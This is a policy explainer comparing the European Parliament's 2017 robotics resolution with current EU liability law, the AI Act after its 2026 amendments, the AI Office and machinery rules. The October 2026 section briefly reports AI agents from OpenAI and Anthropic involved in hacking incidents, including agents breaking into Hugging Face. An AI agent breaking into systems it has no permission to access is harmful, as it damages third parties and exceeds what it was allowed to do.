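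Insurance remains voluntary under the directive, though national law may require it. The EU's rules on compulsory motor insurance don't cover most pavement robots, because they exclude vehicles that can't go faster than 14 km/h. Member states can choose whether to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't get money from anyone liable. The directive bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a liable company owes the victim, which rules out the limited liability that Parliament had suggested for those who paid into a fund. Of the main options from 2017, EU law contains only strict liability, which has applied to manufacturers since 1985.

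### When the new rules start

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. If a robot sold in 2025 hits someone in 2027, the victim will generally have to rely on the old rules. The original text set the starting point a day later, so neither directive covered products sold on 9 December. The EU corrected this mistake in May 2026.

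The date will have different effects in different member states. If a state transposes the directive late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. States that transpose it on time may still differ on compensation for pain and on the defence for undiscoverable defects.

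### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI liability directive in February 2025. According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. It was predicting deadlock, since Parliament and the Council hadn't yet tried to negotiate a common text and Parliament had no position. Parliament had paused work on the file until the AI Act was adopted, and it expected Voss's draft report in June 2025 and a plenary vote in February 2026.

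The prediction was still reasonable. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative handling the file for the internal market committee, welcomed the withdrawal. In May 2025, his committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the directive, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reported. Even Voss, who led the file for JURI and supported the directive, was cautious. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported that he argued it could bring together 27 different national liability laws, but told colleagues that if it added nothing for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it".

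Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, then asked the Commission to bring back an updated version of the 2022 directive. They called it an essential complement to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. A July 2025 study for JURI found that neither the 2022 directive nor the new product liability rules dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and it recommended a separate strict liability regime, as reported in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. That regime would be closer to Parliament's 2020 draft than to the 2022 directive.

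The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. JURI considered challenging the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice but decided against it on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. If the pedestrian in the delivery robot example wanted to sue the courier company for carelessness, she would now have to rely on national law alone.

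### The dispute in October 2026

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in hacking incidents, some Members of Parliament called for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission (E-10-2026-003743). The subject came up again on 22 October 2026 in a plenary debate on global AI rules, described in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

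Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone expects to pay. In an interview a few days earlier, Benifei had said that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

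Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led work on the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law amending the AI Act, took the opposite view. She thought the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on "a completely different planet" for demanding more while European developers fell behind. But support for liability rules also came from the centre-right. In the same debate Voss, a member of Kokalari's political group, proposed an international inspection system for AI that would include liability requirements.

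The hacking incidents are a better example of what is missing than the phone charger. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive already makes a manufacturer pay if defective software injures someone, but a business can't claim its own losses under it because it compensates only natural persons. It also may not cover a model still in testing, which is not necessarily on the market or in service yet. The AI Liability Directive could have helped such a business prove its case, but only if the business could also show that the developer had been at fault.

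## Which of the other proposals appear in the AI Act?

Most of the 2017 resolution dealt with subjects other than liability, and many of its proposals have some counterpart in the AI Act. The table compares them with the Act as it has stood since 27 July 2026, when the AI Omnibus amended it. "Changed" means that the Act has a rule on the same subject that works differently or covers different machines. A match doesn't prove that the resolution influenced the Act, because the Act's drafters could have taken the idea from older product law, the ethics guidelines or elsewhere.

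| Proposal in the 2017 resolution | Nearest provision in the AI Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of smart robots, which need a physical body (paragraph 1) | Article 3(1): definition of an AI system | Changed |
| EU register of advanced robots (paragraph 2) | Articles 49 and 71: database of high-risk systems | Changed |
| "Black box" recorder (paragraph 12) | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): automatic logs | Changed |
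| Intelligible reasons for decisions (paragraph 12) | Articles 13 and 86: information for users, right to an explanation | Changed |
| Human control at all times (paragraph 3) and kill switches (designers' licence) | Article 14: human oversight | Changed |
| Robots identifiable as robots (designers' licence) | Article 50(1): disclosure to users | Present |
| Common criteria for real-world testing areas (paragraph 23) | Articles 57 to 60a: sandboxes and real-world tests | Changed |
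| Voluntary charter and model licences (paragraph 11 and annex) | Article 95: codes of conduct | Changed |
| Deposit of source code for medical implants (paragraph 38) | Article 74(13): authorities' access to source code | Absent |
| Monitoring of job trends (paragraph 43) | Article 26(7): notice to workers | Absent |
| EU agency for robotics and AI (paragraphs 16 and 17) | Articles 3(47), 64, 75 to 75d and 88: the AI Office | Changed |

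### Definition and register

The resolution's definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical support, a condition that the AI Act does not include. Article 3(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore an AI system. A robot comes under the Act because of the software that controls it, regardless of its physical form.

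Both definitions do refer to autonomy and make learning optional. Parliament marked learning as an optional criterion, and under the Act an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the Act's wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. That definition is a much more likely source than the resolution.

The register has changed more than the definition. Article 71 requires the Commission to set up an EU database, but according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only systems with a use listed in Annex III need to be registered. These include listed systems that their providers have concluded pose no significant risk. AI used as a safety component in road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity is registered in national databases instead.

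A factory robot or a surgical robot doesn't belong in the database unless its software has a use listed in the Act, such as marking exams. Each entry describes a system, whereas Parliament had wanted each robot to have its own number, which an injured person could use to find its compensation fund. Article 71 has applied since August 2026, but the rules on which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so providers probably have little to register yet.

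### Records, reasons and control

Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that recorded every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. The current text of *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a narrower duty. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to spot risks and monitor how the system works. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For other systems, a log could record when the software rejected an applicant but not why.

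The applicant could ask for the reason under Article 86. If a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or rights, the organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. Parliament had proposed a higher standard, that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. The European Commission accepts in its overview *AI Act* that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Enforcing Parliament's standard would have kept much of today's machine learning, including large language models, off the EU market.

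On human control, the Act is closer to the resolution. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must also be able to override its output and stop it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. A robot holding a patient, for example, shouldn't simply lose power. Parliament had recommended that designers include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". But EU machinery law already required emergency stops on most machines before 2017, so the stop button is weak evidence that the Act borrowed from the resolution.

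The closest match is on disclosure. In its model licence, Parliament asked designers to make robots identifiable as robots when they interact with humans. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers chatbots as well as talking robots. This idea, too, is older than the resolution, as a British research council published principles in 2011 that said a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

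### Testing, voluntary codes and what was left out

Parliament asked the Commission for uniform criteria that member states would use to choose areas for experiments with robots. The Act instead regulates the tests themselves. A company that wants to test a high-risk system before selling it generally needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this kind of testing from Annex III systems to AI in products such as medical devices.

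The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of machinery, vehicles and aircraft under frameworks that they write themselves, alone or jointly. They must notify the Commission of these frameworks. Authorities in states that allow the tests must remove practical obstacles, including obstacles to using public infrastructure. This addresses Parliament's complaint about barriers to testing in cities and on roads. But a company may still face different conditions in each country, and some countries may not allow the tests at all.

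Under Article 95 of the Act, the AI Office and member states also encourage companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct. These may apply some of the high-risk requirements to other AI or draw on the EU's ethics guidelines. Parliament had written its own charter for engineers, whereas the Act leaves companies and their associations to write the codes. Some recommendations in Parliament's licence for designers, such as traceability, are now compulsory for high-risk systems.

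Less of the licence for users appears in the Act. Article 26 imposes duties on businesses and public bodies that use high-risk AI, but the Act exempts people who use AI privately, whom Parliament's licence also covered. Its instructions included switching off video monitors during intimate procedures. The code for research ethics committees has no counterpart in the Act, because the Act leaves ethical review to other laws.

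Two of Parliament's more specific ideas are missing from the Act. Parliament wanted manufacturers of vital medical devices, such as robotic prostheses, to deposit design instructions and source code with independent bodies, which could repair and update a device if its manufacturer stopped supporting it. Article 74(13) of the Act lets authorities see a high-risk system's source code when they can't otherwise check that it complies, but this wouldn't help a patient whose supplier had gone bankrupt.

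Parliament also asked the Commission to monitor which jobs robots were creating and destroying. The Act doesn't require this, as one might expect of a law about putting products on the market, and the Commission could do the monitoring without new legislation. The Act does regulate AI that employers use to recruit and manage workers, and it requires employers to tell workers before introducing a high-risk system.

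### From an agency to an office

The agency that Parliament proposed would have advised public authorities, monitored robotics across sectors, identified best practice and recommended new rules. It would have had its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts. Parliament did not ask for it to investigate or fine companies.

The Commission rejected Parliament's proposed agency in 2017 but created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. Article 3(47) of the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to it in the Act means the Commission. Unlike a typical EU agency, the Office has no separate legal personality or management board. Its money comes through the Commission's budget. The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources", which depends on the annual budget procedure.

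Parliament had tried again to get an independent body in its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, which proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality. This proposal was dropped during the negotiations with the Council.

The Office is much more powerful than the agency would have been. It enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Since the Omnibus, it has also had sole charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that including models from the same group went beyond the Commission's proposal and matched what the Council wanted.

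Under Articles 75a to 75c, the Office can demand information, enter business premises, seal records and fine companies. For banned practices, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the amended law. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

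There is a legal reason to keep such powers inside the Commission. Since 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to separate bodies, and deciding whether to fine a company or ban its product involves a lot of discretion. The drawback is that the Commission also promotes investment in AI and its wider use, and it proposed delaying the high-risk rules that its own Office will help enforce. An agency would have been further from those political choices, but the tasks Parliament proposed for it would only have allowed it to give advice.

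The AI Office also has little to do with robots. It alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for AI related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, including machinery and medical devices. If a company puts its own model into a humanoid robot for factories, the Office supervises the model, but national authorities normally supervise the robot.

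### How Parliament keeps watch

Parliament wanted a yearly report on developments in robotics. Article 112 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires something similar. Each year, the Commission must consider whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, it must also evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources or needs an "upgrade".

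JURI no longer leads Parliament's work on AI. The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act together and then set up a group to monitor how the EU applies it. JURI, which had set up its own working group on robotics in 2015, asked to join the monitoring group in 2024.

In 2026, some Members called for a standing committee on AI and robotics. A monitoring group can question officials and follow how the Act is applied, but a standing committee can also take charge of bills and draft Parliament's amendments to them. Creating one would put AI and robotics under a single committee, although other committees would probably still want a say on matters such as liability and policing.

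Parliament can also block some of the detailed rules that the Commission will write under the Act. This matters most for robots, because the Omnibus leaves many of their requirements to such rules.

### Where robots stand now

The EU has no general law on robots. Most industrial and service robots come under EU machinery rules. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to AREA (2026), a trade association for refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. The AI Act adds requirements for some of the AI inside robots.

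Under Article 6(1), a robot's AI is high-risk if the robot needs an outside conformity check and the AI is a safety component of it or is itself the product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a robot faster or more convenient, unless its failure would endanger people. The software in the delivery robot that learned to take corners tightly was saving time, but it would count as a safety component because a mistake could injure a pedestrian. It would be high-risk only if the robot also needed an outside check, which the Machinery Regulation requires for certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning.

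Originally, manufacturers of high-risk robots would have had to comply directly with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which covers products that the EU regulates mainly through their own laws. Under Article 2(2), hardly any of the AI Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data quality, logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

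| Robot with high-risk AI | Where its AI requirements will come from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or delivery robot | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | The AI Act, alongside the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car or drone | Vehicle or aviation law, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No single date |
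| Classroom robot that marks exams | The AI Act, because marking exams is a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the Commission proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that enough standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, Cuatrecasas reports. Once the duties apply, a manufacturer can still sell a model that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

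Moving machinery to Section B spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping sets of requirements. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery. The risk is that protection now depends on rules that don't exist yet. The Omnibus requires these rules to be consistent with the AI Act's level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can reject them within two months, or four if either asks for more time. But Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in them, so a factory would not have the AI Act's duties to assign trained people to oversee a high-risk robot and to tell workers about it in advance, though workplace safety law would still apply.

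The Machinery Regulation has some requirements for machines that learn. They must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their safety software must record data about its decisions, which the manufacturer or user keeps for a year in case an authority asks for it. This recording requirement is closer to the black box Parliament proposed than anything in the AI Act, although it covers only decisions related to safety. The Commission was already reviewing its machinery rules when it replied to Parliament in 2017.

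### What Parliament did not foresee

The chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, is the largest part of the AI Act with no counterpart in the resolution. Parliament had discussed machines with particular jobs, such as driving, surgery or care. A general-purpose model can write a letter, plan a robot's movements or help a hacker, and its developer can't know in advance how every customer will use it. The Act therefore requires the model's developer to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Parliament could hardly have planned for this in February 2017, four months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that most of these models use.

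Parliament also did not address deepfakes or the labelling of AI-generated images and text. It was concerned about privacy and discrimination, but it did not propose banning particular uses of AI. The Act now bans nine practices by the Commission's count, including scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

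Parliament's only requests concerning the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect were for research into long-term risks and a public dialogue. The Act has no rule about superhuman AI as such, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Recital 110 includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible risks.
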